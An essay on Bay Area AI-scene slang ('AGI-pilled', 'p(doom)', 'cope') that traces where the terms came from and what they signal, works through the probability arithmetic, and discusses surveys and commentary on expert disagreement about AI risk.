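On 13 June 2026, an OpenAI employee known as roon described a more flattering meaning. In a post on X, roon wrote that San Franciscans use "AGI-pilled" for people who reason well about the future, and called it a good proxy for human capital, the economists' term for the skills and knowledge that make a person productive. This is the clearest claim on record that the word marks status. The status belongs to the person described as AGI-pilled, whether or not they use the word themselves.

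One person replied that they had never heard the word used that way, which suggests that the usage is local or new, though roon may still be right about the people roon talks to. Another, Matjaž Leonardis, described this use of the word as a way of saying that disagreement reflects badly on you. If "AGI-pilled" means both "expects AGI soon" and "reasons well", anyone who doubts that AGI is near is a poor reasoner by definition, and nobody has to answer their arguments.

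In fairness to roon, a proxy can be accurate. People who took AGI seriously before ChatGPT foresaw something that most experts missed, so an employer could once have learned something from the belief. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 100 engineers are good forecasters, and that 40 of those 50 are AGI-pilled, compared with 20 of the other 50. An AGI-pilled engineer then has a two in three chance of being a good forecaster, compared with one in two for an engineer picked at random. If the belief becomes fashionable and 45 in each group profess it, the chance for an AGI-pilled engineer also falls to one in two, and the label is useless as a proxy.

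Believing in AGI is probably no longer much of a sign that a person thinks independently. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on "the lunatic fringe", and that DeepMind's founders still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. Goertzel told the magazine that his generation needed vision and stubbornness to work on AGI, and added, half joking, that it is now almost what a grandmother would recommend for getting a job.

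### Does the word assume that AGI is coming?

Leonardis objected to one use of the word, but a broader objection applies to all of them. In this metaphor a pill reveals the truth, so calling believers "pilled" implies that they have seen something real that everybody else has missed. Dictionaries differ on whether what the pill reveals is true. The Cambridge dictionary, which Prażmo quotes, defines a red pill as beliefs or information that let people "see the world as it really is". Dictionary.com's entry for *red pill* describes an unpleasant but "supposedly true" idea, which leaves open whether the idea is true.

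A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Linguists test for one by negating the sentence or turning it into a question, because a presupposition stays the same in both. "She knows that AGI is near" presupposes that AGI is near, and so do "She doesn't know that AGI is near" and "Does she know that AGI is near?" But "She expects AGI soon" leaves open whether AGI is near, as do its negative and question forms.

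Calling someone "AGI-pilled" suggests, at most, that the belief is true, and speakers can cancel that suggestion. A doubter can say "He's AGI-pilled, and he's wrong" without contradiction, but not "He knows that AGI is near, and he's wrong". A believer who says "She isn't AGI-pilled" may well mean that she hasn't caught up, but a doubter can say it too, perhaps with approval. Some of the condescension people hear also comes from other words, such as "yet". "She isn't AGI-pilled yet" implies that she will come to believe it, but so does "She isn't convinced yet".

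The negative sentence describes a skeptic only by what she lacks, which is a drawback. It fits both a woman who has never thought about AGI and one who has read the main papers and concluded that AGI is decades away, while "She expects AGI after 2050" states the second woman's view. But any name for a group of believers has the same limitation when negated. "She isn't a Christian" covers Buddhists as well as people who have never thought about religion, and nobody takes it as evidence for Christianity.

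The metaphor also misrepresents how people change their minds. Neo converts all at once, but *Mountains of Evidence* (Marwick and Furl, 2025), a study of how members of far-right online communities describe their own "redpilling", treats it as a process. Brewminate's *The Alt-Right Pipeline* reports that people speak of being red-pilled on one issue and then on another. The politics of those groups have no bearing on AI, but the word has the same history in both places, and the San Francisco accounts are just as gradual. The *gateway drug* blogger drifts from one tool to the next over months. Sun's request for the "most" AGI-pilled person only makes sense if people can be pilled to different degrees, unlike in the film.

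Years of joking have weakened the suffix further. A man who says he is fish oil-pilled is understood to mean only that he has become keen on fish oil. Prażmo finds that people now mostly use the ending ironically, to keep some distance from a new enthusiasm. An engineer who tells her family that she has become "a bit AGI-pilled" may be apologising for a belief she knows they will find odd. Some of the older pose survives. The New Atlantis observes that talk of the red pill conveys a belief that one is marginalised for daring to hold dangerous truths, although almost anyone can use the phrase. That pose is hard to keep up in San Francisco, where people who expect AGI run some of the most valuable companies in the world.

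Lee's article is the best evidence that the word can be neutral. He wrote in 2025 that he didn't think human-level intelligence was very close, and he called people who disagreed AGI-pilled without apparent mockery or deference. He put skeptics who think AI is practically useless at the other extreme and himself between the two. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also held a middle position. He thought AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would take a decade to mature rather than a year. Lee's article has no slang term for this position, so he explains it by contrast with the two extremes. A person who finds AI impressive but doubts that AGI is near may therefore have more explaining to do than a believer. The word "AGI-pilled" is only part of the reason, since moderate positions on most subjects lack a catchy name.

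### Sun on faith, field-building and signalling

Sun thinks the trouble lies in the term "AGI" itself. She uses the history of its definitions to argue that it serves faith, field-building and in-group signalling. Goertzel's early version required a system to have some understanding and control of itself and to learn to solve problems that were unknown when its makers built it. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI, proposed an "employment test" that measured what fraction of human jobs machines could do acceptably. Later definitions, such as the profit figure in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, moved further towards things a company can measure and achieve. Some people have resisted this shift, including François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Sun notices that believers have kept the same sense of mission even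 as the goal has repeatedly changed. She concludes in her jasmi.news essay that the AGI-pilled share the conviction that machines will soon out-think people, along with "a feeling of existential weight".

The claim about field-building is well supported. Legg told MIT Technology Review that he had no especially clear definition in mind when he suggested the name, and that he thought of AGI more as a field of study than as a thing to build. Goertzel credits the annual conference he helped found in 2008 with keeping the term in use, because more students came each year.

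The argument that belief in AGI is a faith rests on its resemblance to religion. Sun writes that many AGI researchers see their work as something like raising a genius alien child. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the tech world's talk about AI. Epstein trained as humanist clergy and can recognize religious behavior, but a belief held in a religious manner can still be true.

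Sun is least useful on signalling. She calls AGI a shibboleth, and her anecdotes make that plausible, but she doesn't show that anyone gains or loses standing by using the term.

The best reply to Sun is that an imprecise term can still support a real forecast. If machines could do 5 per cent of jobs acceptably in one year and 90 per cent some years later, people might never agree on the day AGI arrived. But they would agree that something enormous had happened, and anyone who had predicted it would have been right. Sun accepts much of this. She compares AI to climate change, where the damage grows whether or not anybody can name the exact tipping point, and says she will probably keep using the phrase "building AGI" because it is good shorthand for an outlook.

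She also predicted that some company would declare it had reached AGI, everyone would argue on Twitter about whether it counted, and the outside world would look basically the same as the day before. The argument over OpenAI's "AGI era" in September 2026 went much as she expected.

### Heaven's comparison with conspiracy theories

Heaven goes further and compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He grants that it is "not exactly" one, and he doesn't dismiss what AI researchers have achieved. But he argues that both kinds of belief survive failed predictions, promise a better future to those who uncover a hidden truth, and offer rescue from the world's horrors.

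Heaven's main example of a failed prediction is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. It disappointed enthusiasts, who pushed back their dates for AGI and went on believing. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told Heaven about his earlier research on People Unlimited, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the survivors decided that the dead must have brought it on themselves.

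Heaven also describes feeling like an outsider. Researchers who mention AGI as a given seem to him to know something he doesn't, and none of them has ever been able to tell him what it is. The pill metaphor fits this experience because in the film Morpheus can't explain the truth to Neo and has to show him.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who thought AGI was perhaps five years away, told MIT Technology Review that Heaven had it "completely backwards". Krueger sees the belief that AGI won't happen as the article of faith, and thinks the skeptics are denying the obvious. He admitted that nobody knows for sure. His reply mostly makes the same accusation against the skeptics, and the two sides could keep accusing each other indefinitely.

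A better defence is that believers revised their forecasts after GPT-5. Someone who expected AGI in 2027, saw a weak release and changed the date to 2030 was updating in line with Bayes' rule. The immortalists, by contrast, did not treat any death as evidence against their belief. Belief in AGI would deserve the comparison if no result could weaken it. Heaven has a point here, because a vague definition makes it easy to postpone AGI indefinitely. Kelly Joyce, a sociologist he interviewed, says the technology industry has always promised too much, a more ordinary explanation that may account for much of the same evidence.

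Events since Heaven's article have also favoured the believers. He asked near the end what would follow if AI stopped getting better. Over the next year it got much better, as GPT-6 Astra's scores in unfamiliar test environments illustrate. That doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, or whether it already has, but People Unlimited never had a year of comparable progress.

### Hiring believers

Heaven suspects that the companies gain most from the belief, and recruitment is one way they could. He repeats a senior AI executive's remark that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were any further off, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays very well. The quip is anonymous, but Sun's essay describes a case that fits it. A friend of hers came to San Francisco to decide whether to leave his finance job for a leading AI company. He wondered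 aloud whether AI would be revolutionary or just a normal technology like the internet, and his decision seemed to depend on the answer.

Some employers state plainly what they want applicants to believe about AI. AI Digest, which runs public demonstrations of AI agents, listed among its "nice-to-haves" the belief that artificial superintelligence is plausible within a decade and that its effects will be transformative and potentially negative. An applicant who thinks AGI is far off would score lower on that item however fluent their slang, but it was one of several, alongside good writing and good design. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind is hiring a post-AGI research scientist* describes a job whose title seems to imply that AGI will arrive, although an employer can plan for AGI without predicting it.

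Employers can have good reasons to ask whether an applicant is "AGI-pilled". An organisation that prepares for superintelligence will get little work out of someone who considers the subject absurd. It can still allow disagreement. Forethought, a research organisation, tells applicants that it takes ideas such as an intelligence explosion seriously, but that it has no house views and is happy for staff to publish things their colleagues strongly disagree with.

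Employers tend to keep slang out of formal job advertisements, so these are a poor place to look for the word "AGI-pilled". If founders or investors do ask for AGI-pilled people, they probably ask a friend for an introduction, as Sun did.

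## "What's your p(doom)?": a probability used as an introduction

The "p" in p(doom) is mathematical shorthand for probability, as in p(heads) for a coin toss, so people answer "What's your p(doom)?" with a percentage.

The term began as a joke. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay attacking the term, traces it to rationalist circles in the late 2000s. The earliest known example is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that they wanted attention or a heroic part to play. He meant the end of the world from any cause, not just AI. Tyler used the term again in 2010, but the next person known to have used it is the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in a published discussion with members of Yudkowsky's institute in late 2021. Shah may have coined it independently, so today's usage may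 not come from Tyler's comment.

Most people outside those circles first heard it in 2023, after ChatGPT came out and prominent AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) explained to Australians that AI experts had been asking one another for their p(doom). Marantz reports that in December Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked each guest at a forum on AI for theirs. Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, was there and told Marantz that such ideas had once been too strange even for San Francisco.

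### The question at parties

Marantz found that people at Bay Area gatherings open conversations by asking for each other's p(doom), just as they ask about timelines. At Katja Grace's dinner in West Berkeley, Paul Crowley, a cryptographer who worked on Android, put his at "well above eighty per cent". The other guests didn't want to commit themselves and left the answer to Grace, who said she was too uncertain to narrow hers beyond "between ten and ninety per cent", and that even ten per cent would be unacceptably high. The number was a small part of a long conversation. The guests had also been arguing about whether intelligence is dangerous in the first place, and Grace had pointed out that mice do fine in a world with elephants.

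Nicole Levin describes a brisker exchange in *The doom scale*, an opinion piece for the Israeli business paper Calcalist. Levin, an executive at an AI startup, had been in Silicon Valley for almost a year and had often heard the question asked as casually as people talk about the weather. In the living room of a mansion that ten tech workers shared, a researcher called Kevin asked for her number. A product manager called Diana gave hers as 35 and Kevin's as about 60, then recited the figures for Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Yudkowsky. Levin wondered whether "the end" meant human extinction, mass unemployment or an economic crisis. When asked again, she realised she couldn't avoid answering and said "maybe twenty", mainly because she is an optimist. She thought everybody there understood that the numbers meant little.

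Levin's story is good evidence that the question works as an introduction. A stranger who asks it learns in a few seconds whether the other person knows the term, takes the subject seriously and is willing to answer. The stranger learns much less about AI, since Levin answered without knowing what she was estimating.

### One forecast, four answers

Levin's confusion was reasonable, because people define the term differently. Marantz defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will annihilate everyone if it becomes smarter than people. ABC News includes cases where people use AI against humanity. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, which calls the question pseudo-scientific, defines it as how strongly a person believes that a superintelligence will kill all humans in the coming decades. Marantz's definition assumes that AI becomes smarter than people, while the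 Spectator's doesn't and adds a rough deadline.

The definition changes the answer even for one person with fixed opinions. A hypothetical engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that humans lose control of it if it does, and a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies if they lose control. The probability of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. If she is asked to assume AGI, she leaves out the first number and gets 10 per cent. If "doom" includes surviving under machines that humans can't control, she leaves out only the last number and gets 30 per cent. If both apply, her answer is 50 per cent.

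| What counts as doom | Overall chance | Chance if AGI arrives by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 10% |
| Loss of control, whether or not people survive | 30% | 50% |

She can truthfully give any of the four. At a party, 6 per cent would make her sound relaxed and 50 per cent terrified. If she extends the deadline to 2060, gives AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by then and changes nothing else, her overall chance of extinction rises to 9 per cent.

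Two people can also reach the same figure from opposite opinions. A skeptic might give AGI only a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, but think that humans would then have a 60 per cent chance of losing control and would certainly die if they did. That makes 6 per cent as well. So a low p(doom) may come from someone who thinks AGI is far off, or from someone who expects it soon and trusts people to manage it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the number into four probabilities and gives illustrative scenarios that fit experts' published guesses, without predicting which is right.

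Published figures for real people are just as hard to compare. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, a p(doom) of about 50 per cent, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives him 10 to 20. Both figures come from Hinton, who has said that his own impression is above 50 per cent, but that he lowers it to 10 to 20 after allowing for what other people think. *The Economics of p(doom)* also gives about 50 per cent for Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In 2023 he gave roughly that probability to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20 per cent to an AI takeover.

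Averages can also obscure what people mean by "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that experts use the word differently, but it reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4 per cent from a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose question covered both extinction and similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent, so a minority of high answers pulled the mean up.

*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post by Isaac King (2024), lists several more meanings, including the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and the chance that it does so within two hundred. A commenter on the post uses two invented people, Alice and Bob, to show how this can cause confusion. Both think that AI will very probably take power away from humans, and neither is particularly worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts losing power as doom and gives a p(doom) of 90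 per cent. Bob, who takes doom to mean extinction, gives 5 per cent, which he considers a risk worth taking. Alice now believes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. In fact he thinks it 95 per cent likely that they won't, and he accepts that in exchange for having AI. They agree about what will probably happen but disagree about whether losing power would be acceptable.

One more question would clear this up. Alice and Bob would probably ask it over a long dinner, but might never ask it on X.

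### King's complaint

King urged people who want to reduce the risk from AI to drop the term. He thought it had become a shibboleth for their subculture and an easy target for everyone else. He wrote that many people had started giving a high p(doom) as an in-group signal or to start a conversation, and that this corrupted honest discussion of the actual probabilities. He drew mostly on his own experience of arguing on Twitter and labelled the post "complete speculation". In a footnote he recalled a joke that too low a p(doom) could now get a person barred from the effective altruists' cuddle pile, but he couldn't find it again.

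King doesn't explain how the signalling would distort people's estimates. Some people might exaggerate to impress their friends, while others might sincerely defer too much. Suppose five of six guests privately think the risk is 10 per cent, and the sixth, whom the others admire, thinks it is 50. The average is about 17 per cent. If the admired guest speaks first and the others each say 30 out of respect for her judgement, the average of the stated figures is about 33 per cent. A newcomer who takes the six answers for independent opinions will come away with an estimate twice the guests' original average. Deference can also push figures down, as it did with Hinton's.

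People also face no penalty for giving a wrong p(doom). A Cosmos Institute essay contrasts the term with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before the age of six. Anyone could repeat his sums. Modern forecasters can be checked too. When they say 17 per cent on hundreds of questions, others can count whether about 17 per cent of those things happen. Human extinction can't be tested this way because there is no such set of cases. If AI turns out well, someone who said 30 per cent can reply that they gave that outcome a 70 per cent chance. The essay asserts, without evidence, that some people adopt the term to show membership of the in-group, but its point about testing strengthens King's argument, because a party guest can add ten points to her p(doom) to please her friends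 and nobody can show that she is wrong.

The essay is less convincing about how widely the estimates vary. It compares AI researchers to cardiologists who study the same scans and put one patient's probability of heart failure anywhere between 0.1 and 99 per cent. Unlike the cardiologists, AI researchers are often answering different questions, so some of the variation in their estimates comes from the wording.

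A p(doom) is still open to criticism even though nobody can score it. The invented engineer's 60 per cent for AGI by 2040 is an ordinary forecast, which others can score along with her other forecasts. People can also examine the reasons for a change. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) explains a rise from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent in just over a year, or from odds of about 0.035 to about 0.21. By Bayes' rule, the year's evidence would have to be about six times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, and readers can judge whether it was that strong. The two decimal places may be meant as a joke, since nobody can estimate the chance of doom that precisely.

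### The word or the belief?

One commenter told King that he had missed the bigger picture, because believing in a substantial chance that AI kills everyone is a shibboleth a thousand times stronger than the term "p(doom)", and much easier to ridicule. That seems right about most outsiders, who would be just as alarmed to hear of a one in five chance of AI killing everybody whether or not the speaker used the term.

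King disagreed, though he wasn't sure exactly why. He suspected that people react to familiar phrases more than to ideas, so that praising embryo selection gets a hearing where praising eugenics makes enemies. If listeners treat someone who says "My p(doom) is 20 per cent" just like someone who says "I think there's a one in five chance that AI will kill us all", they are responding to the belief rather than the jargon.

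Another reply was that people need numbers. King recommended plain warnings for general audiences, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". A commenter objected that people could answer that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and couldn't see how to rebut that without probabilities. Vague words can also hide a disagreement inside the scene. Two researchers may agree that the risk is "serious" when one means one in a thousand and the other nine in ten. Once they give numbers, they can see that they disagree, though the disagreement may turn out to be about what "doom" means.

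This is a good defence of probabilities, but King accepted those. He wanted speakers to name the exact event when talking to people who understand probability. "What chance do you give to AI killing everyone by 2040?" still calls for a number, without the ambiguity of p(doom). Translating "timelines" into plain English loses little, while translating p(doom) adds information. The short form is easier to remember and to shout across a noisy room.

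### High, low and refused answers

The evidence on how listeners interpret different answers is anecdotal. People who work on AI safety may take a high figure as a sign that someone has faced an unpleasant truth, but they also compare it with how the person lives. Diana pointed out that Kevin, whose p(doom) was about 60 per cent, had bought a Tesla that week, and wondered whether he really believed his own number. Marantz repeats a story that the quantum-computing researcher Michael Nielsen told about a senior person at a well-known AI startup whose p(doom) was 50 per cent. Nielsen asked how anyone who believed that could go on building AI. The person replied that in the meantime they could enjoy a nice house and car. Accelerationists take a high figure to mean that the speaker is a "doomer".

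A very low figure can show that someone belongs to the opposing camp. Marc Andreessen added "p(Doom) = 0" to his profile on X, along with "E/acc", using the worriers' notation to show that he wasn't one of them. Zero is clear as a declaration of loyalty but makes little sense as an estimate, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An answer of 5 per cent is harder to interpret. It was the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so it is an ordinary view in the field, but at Grace's dinner it would have been below her range.

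That range, "between ten and ninety per cent", is close to a refusal. Grace said that nearly everyone who was being honest shared her uncertainty, and her guests did not challenge it. Levin, who had been in Silicon Valley for less than a year, felt she had to name a figure. Yudkowsky dislikes the question and has suggested asking people what policy they think would prevent extinction, but lists still give his p(doom) as 95 per cent or more. Perhaps established people can more easily decline to give a number, which would fit Zachariah Brown's remark that listeners judge the same jargon differently depending on who uses it. But the dinner and the house party were different occasions with different guests, so rank may have had nothing to do with it.

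Skeptics have a harder time refusing to give a number. They can argue, as Cosmos Institute does, that no data could support one. But according to King, accelerationists on Twitter also dismiss p(doom) as made up, so a worried listener may mistake a principled refusal for hostility.

Outside the scene, even a modest figure can cause alarm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", in a post that Axios says drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Axios explains that inside a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. That contrast is slightly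 overstated, since Grace also thought 10 per cent unacceptable. The ambiguity of "doom" can't explain the reaction either, because Hubinger had named both the event and the deadline, and people understood the number and found it frightening.

### Do the unworried just not know the literature?

People who give high figures sometimes suspect that those who give low ones haven't done the reading. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for a link between knowledge and concern. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine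 learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The survey therefore measured vocabulary and attitudes rather than stated p(doom)s, which makes it more useful for judging whether familiarity with the terms is linked to particular beliefs.

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Participants who knew the term better were less inclined to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Among participants familiar with the term, 29 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

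The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people, but only 23 per cent of the sample, about 25 people, knew the term at least fairly well. Of these, 15 per cent, or about four people, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew the term less well.

Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further, citing Field as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to the main safety arguments. The correlations can't show this, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Something else may also produce both the worry and the familiarity, as when a student joins a safety fellowship and picks up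 colleagues, opinions and terms in the same few months.

Most of the safety researchers in the sample had come through one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also knew the safety terms better than anyone else. Ten such people could produce much of a correlation this small, even if knowing the terms made no difference among the other hundred. Field also acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

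The survey also included an experiment, which could in principle show cause and effect. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect, and only 87 people got past this stage. Participants spent only a few minutes on an excerpt, so the result doesn't rule out that longer study changes minds.

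A skeptical engineer could use the survey to make the opposite accusation, that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms, but this accusation would be no better supported. Concern was also common among people without the vocabulary. Seventy-seven per cent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, so at least 40 per cent of the sample must have been in both groups.

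## "Cope": treating disagreement as denial

Someone who calls an opinion "cope" is accusing the other person of having seen the evidence, found it unbearable and settled on a more comforting belief. An engineer who says that AGI is fifty years away may be told "that's cope", which is a comment on her state of mind, not on AI. Severin Field investigated a different explanation for disagreement, that people dismiss the risks of AI because they haven't read about them.

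### From coping to "copium"

The ordinary verb "cope" is close to a compliment. Merriam-Webster's *Cope* defines it for children as struggling or trying to manage, "especially with some success". Psychologists use "coping" for everything people do to handle stress, including practical steps. A man who loses his job can cope by applying for others or by deciding that he never liked the work, but the slang noun refers only to consoling beliefs like the second.

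Know Your Meme's *Cope / Seethe* reproduces an Urban Dictionary entry from August 2019 that defines a cope as a strategy "whereby someone rejects a harsh truth, and adopts a less disturbing belief instead". The entry attributes the term to incels, who used it for self-improvement methods they considered useless. The harsh truth was that a man was unattractive, and his cope might be believing that a better haircut would help.

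The noun is a little older than that entry. In *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2026) traced it to October 2016, when a college football fan asked on Twitter whether the story that Florida's team was scared of Louisiana State's was "just a cope for rival fans". Even then, the fan was using the word to explain why people held an opinion.

"Copium" blends "cope" with "opium", likening a comforting belief to a drug. Merriam-Webster's *copium* dates the word to 2000, but the early evidence is hard to interpret. A band called Copium was playing in the English Midlands in 1994, and the Oakland rapper Keak da Sneak released an album called *Copium* in 2003 with the tagline "Counting Other People's Money". In *Blend*, O'Toole (2024) reports finding no clear use before an August 2014 tweet that recommended copium as the best drug for coping. In July 2019,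 a 4chan user posted a picture of Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character popular on imageboards, inhaling copium from a tank. Grammarphobia's *Are ‘hopium’ and ‘copium’ nope-iums?* (2026) reports that people first used the picture to ridicule political losers who refused to accept defeat.

According to Know Your Meme, use of "cope" rose sharply around the American presidential election of 2020, and a Twitter account that mocked Republicans over Donald Trump's loss gained more than 205,000 followers in four months. People often paired the word with "seethe", and "cope and seethe" means that an opponent should go away and be upset about something the speaker considers settled.

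People who call a forecast about AGI "cope" are treating an open question as settled. A man who insists that his candidate won when the official count shows a loss is denying a known fact, but nobody knows yet when AGI will arrive.

### The charge in arguments about AI

In *Yes, you're going to be replaced* (January 2025), the writer Noah Carl complained of "an immense amount of cope about AI", especially from conservatives. He had at first disliked the word because people seemed to apply it to any defence of a position they disagreed with, but he came to find it useful for describing the defence of "a position that you really should have abandoned". In Carl's sense, a person is coping if he keeps arguing for a position that the evidence has refuted, whether he does so for comfort or for any other reason.

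Anyone who uses "cope" this way has to show that the evidence has refuted the position, and Carl tried to. He cited a test in which researchers submitted AI-written answers to an online psychology exam at a British university. Ninety-four per cent went undetected, and the answers earned marks half a grade boundary higher than the students' own. In another study, 200 product ideas came from MBA students and 200 from an AI, and 35 of the 40 that judges liked best were the AI's. These results were good evidence against the claim that AI can't do very much, but much weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive.

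Carl also counted it as cope to admit that AI is impressive while insisting that its effects will be largely or wholly good. By that standard, even an accelerationist who expects AGI next year may be coping.

A LessWrong user, writing in late 2025 or soon after, found "denial, cope and refusal" even among people who work on AI safety. The user blamed an "insecure ape" inside everybody that can't stand to lose its throne, and listed shame about using AI and calls to label AI-assisted writing among the symptoms. Somebody replied that people in AI safety commonly worry about losing control of AI in the 2030s, which would be odd if they were in denial about it. The two may have been talking about different things, since a person can fear the AI of 2035 and still underrate today's. But the proposed symptoms are poor evidence of denial. Cole Wyeth, a researcher who studies a mathematical model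 of an ideal intelligent agent, had asked LessWrong for such labels because he feared that AI might become persuasive enough to manipulate its readers.

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the California company Unanimous AI, made a similar diagnosis in *The rise of AI denialism* (2025). He argued that the public had decided AI was stalling and its output was "slop" because society was entering denial, "the first stage of grief", at the prospect of losing its intellectual supremacy to machines. Rosenberg was sympathetic, and wrote that he felt overwhelmed too.

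Comparing skeptics to grieving people is sympathetic, but it takes the loss for granted, since people grieve for something they have lost or are about to lose. It also makes the diagnosis hard to refute, because only agreement with Rosenberg would count as recovery. In the popular five-stage model, denial gives way to anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. On this model, a skeptic who loses her temper has reached anger, and one who proposes a compromise is bargaining.

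Richard Stevens, a lawyer, objected in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) that Rosenberg had confused denialism with denial. Denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, while denial is an ordinary human reaction to something unpleasant. Somebody who claims that nobody uses language models is a denialist. Stevens argued that most critics make claims that others could examine and perhaps refute, and that calling these critics denialists prejudices readers against them in advance, a fallacy known as poisoning the well. He also pointed out that Rosenberg named nobody who held the views he was diagnosing.

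Stevens was right about the method, but Rosenberg was right that AI was still improving quickly, as developments in 2026 confirmed. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, had a better reason for using the label. He compared one critic of AI to a nineteenth-century priest who calls the railways the devil's work and is proud of never having ridden on one. A person who refuses to try a technology is missing evidence about what it can do, so the complaint is fair whatever her motives.

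None of these writers was reporting a conversation in San Francisco, and "cope" is common across the internet. Using it is therefore a much weaker sign that someone belongs to the AI scene than using "timelines" is.

### From comfort to dismissal

People rarely spell out the reasoning behind "that's cope", but it seems to go like this:

1. The skeptic would find it comforting if AGI were far off.
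2. The comfort explains why the skeptic believes it.
3. Other people can therefore set the belief aside.

The claim about comfort is often true. A translator with a mortgage has good reason to hope that machines won't match her for decades. But comfort doesn't always decide what people believe. The people most frightened of AI have even better reason to hope for slow progress, and many of them expect AGI soon. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR published a graph of how quickly AI was learning to do longer tasks. Wyeth's LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised how people were interpreting the graph. A commenter who had co-written *AI 2027* recalled feeling "slightly relieved" when he first saw it, because it pointed to a later date than he had feared. He still expected AGI in 2028.

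Some skeptics get no comfort from their doubts. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, left a doctoral programme in AI in 2016 because he thought deep learning was a fad. He was badly wrong, but an AI student gets little comfort from deciding that his field is going nowhere.

A person may hold a comforting belief for reasons other than comfort. In an essay of the 1940s, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis wrote that every belief has causes, but some causes are of a special kind called reasons, in a passage that a reader quotes on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). He was attacking the trick of showing that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while sparing oneself the same treatment. The translator may want AGI to be far off, but she may also have noticed, in twenty years of work, where translation software goes wrong. To show that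 she believes this because she wants to, a critic would need evidence that she ignores good arguments, or that she would change her mind if her mortgage were paid off.

Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten predicted that reasonable arguments like those in Alexander's post would hardly change objectors' minds, because many popular objections to AGI were "defense mechanisms by haughty humans". A reader promptly replied that the post was changing their mind. The commenter conceded that the post was valuable for that blog's audience, but stood by the prediction for nearly everyone else. The commenter may be right, since people who read long posts about AI are unusually willing to be argued with. But people in the San Francisco scene are also most likely to use the word "cope" around such readers.

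The weakest step is the one from explaining a belief to dismissing it. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. C. S. Lewis invented a character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realised that he need never refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain how they had come to be so silly. Lewis named this habit Bulverism.

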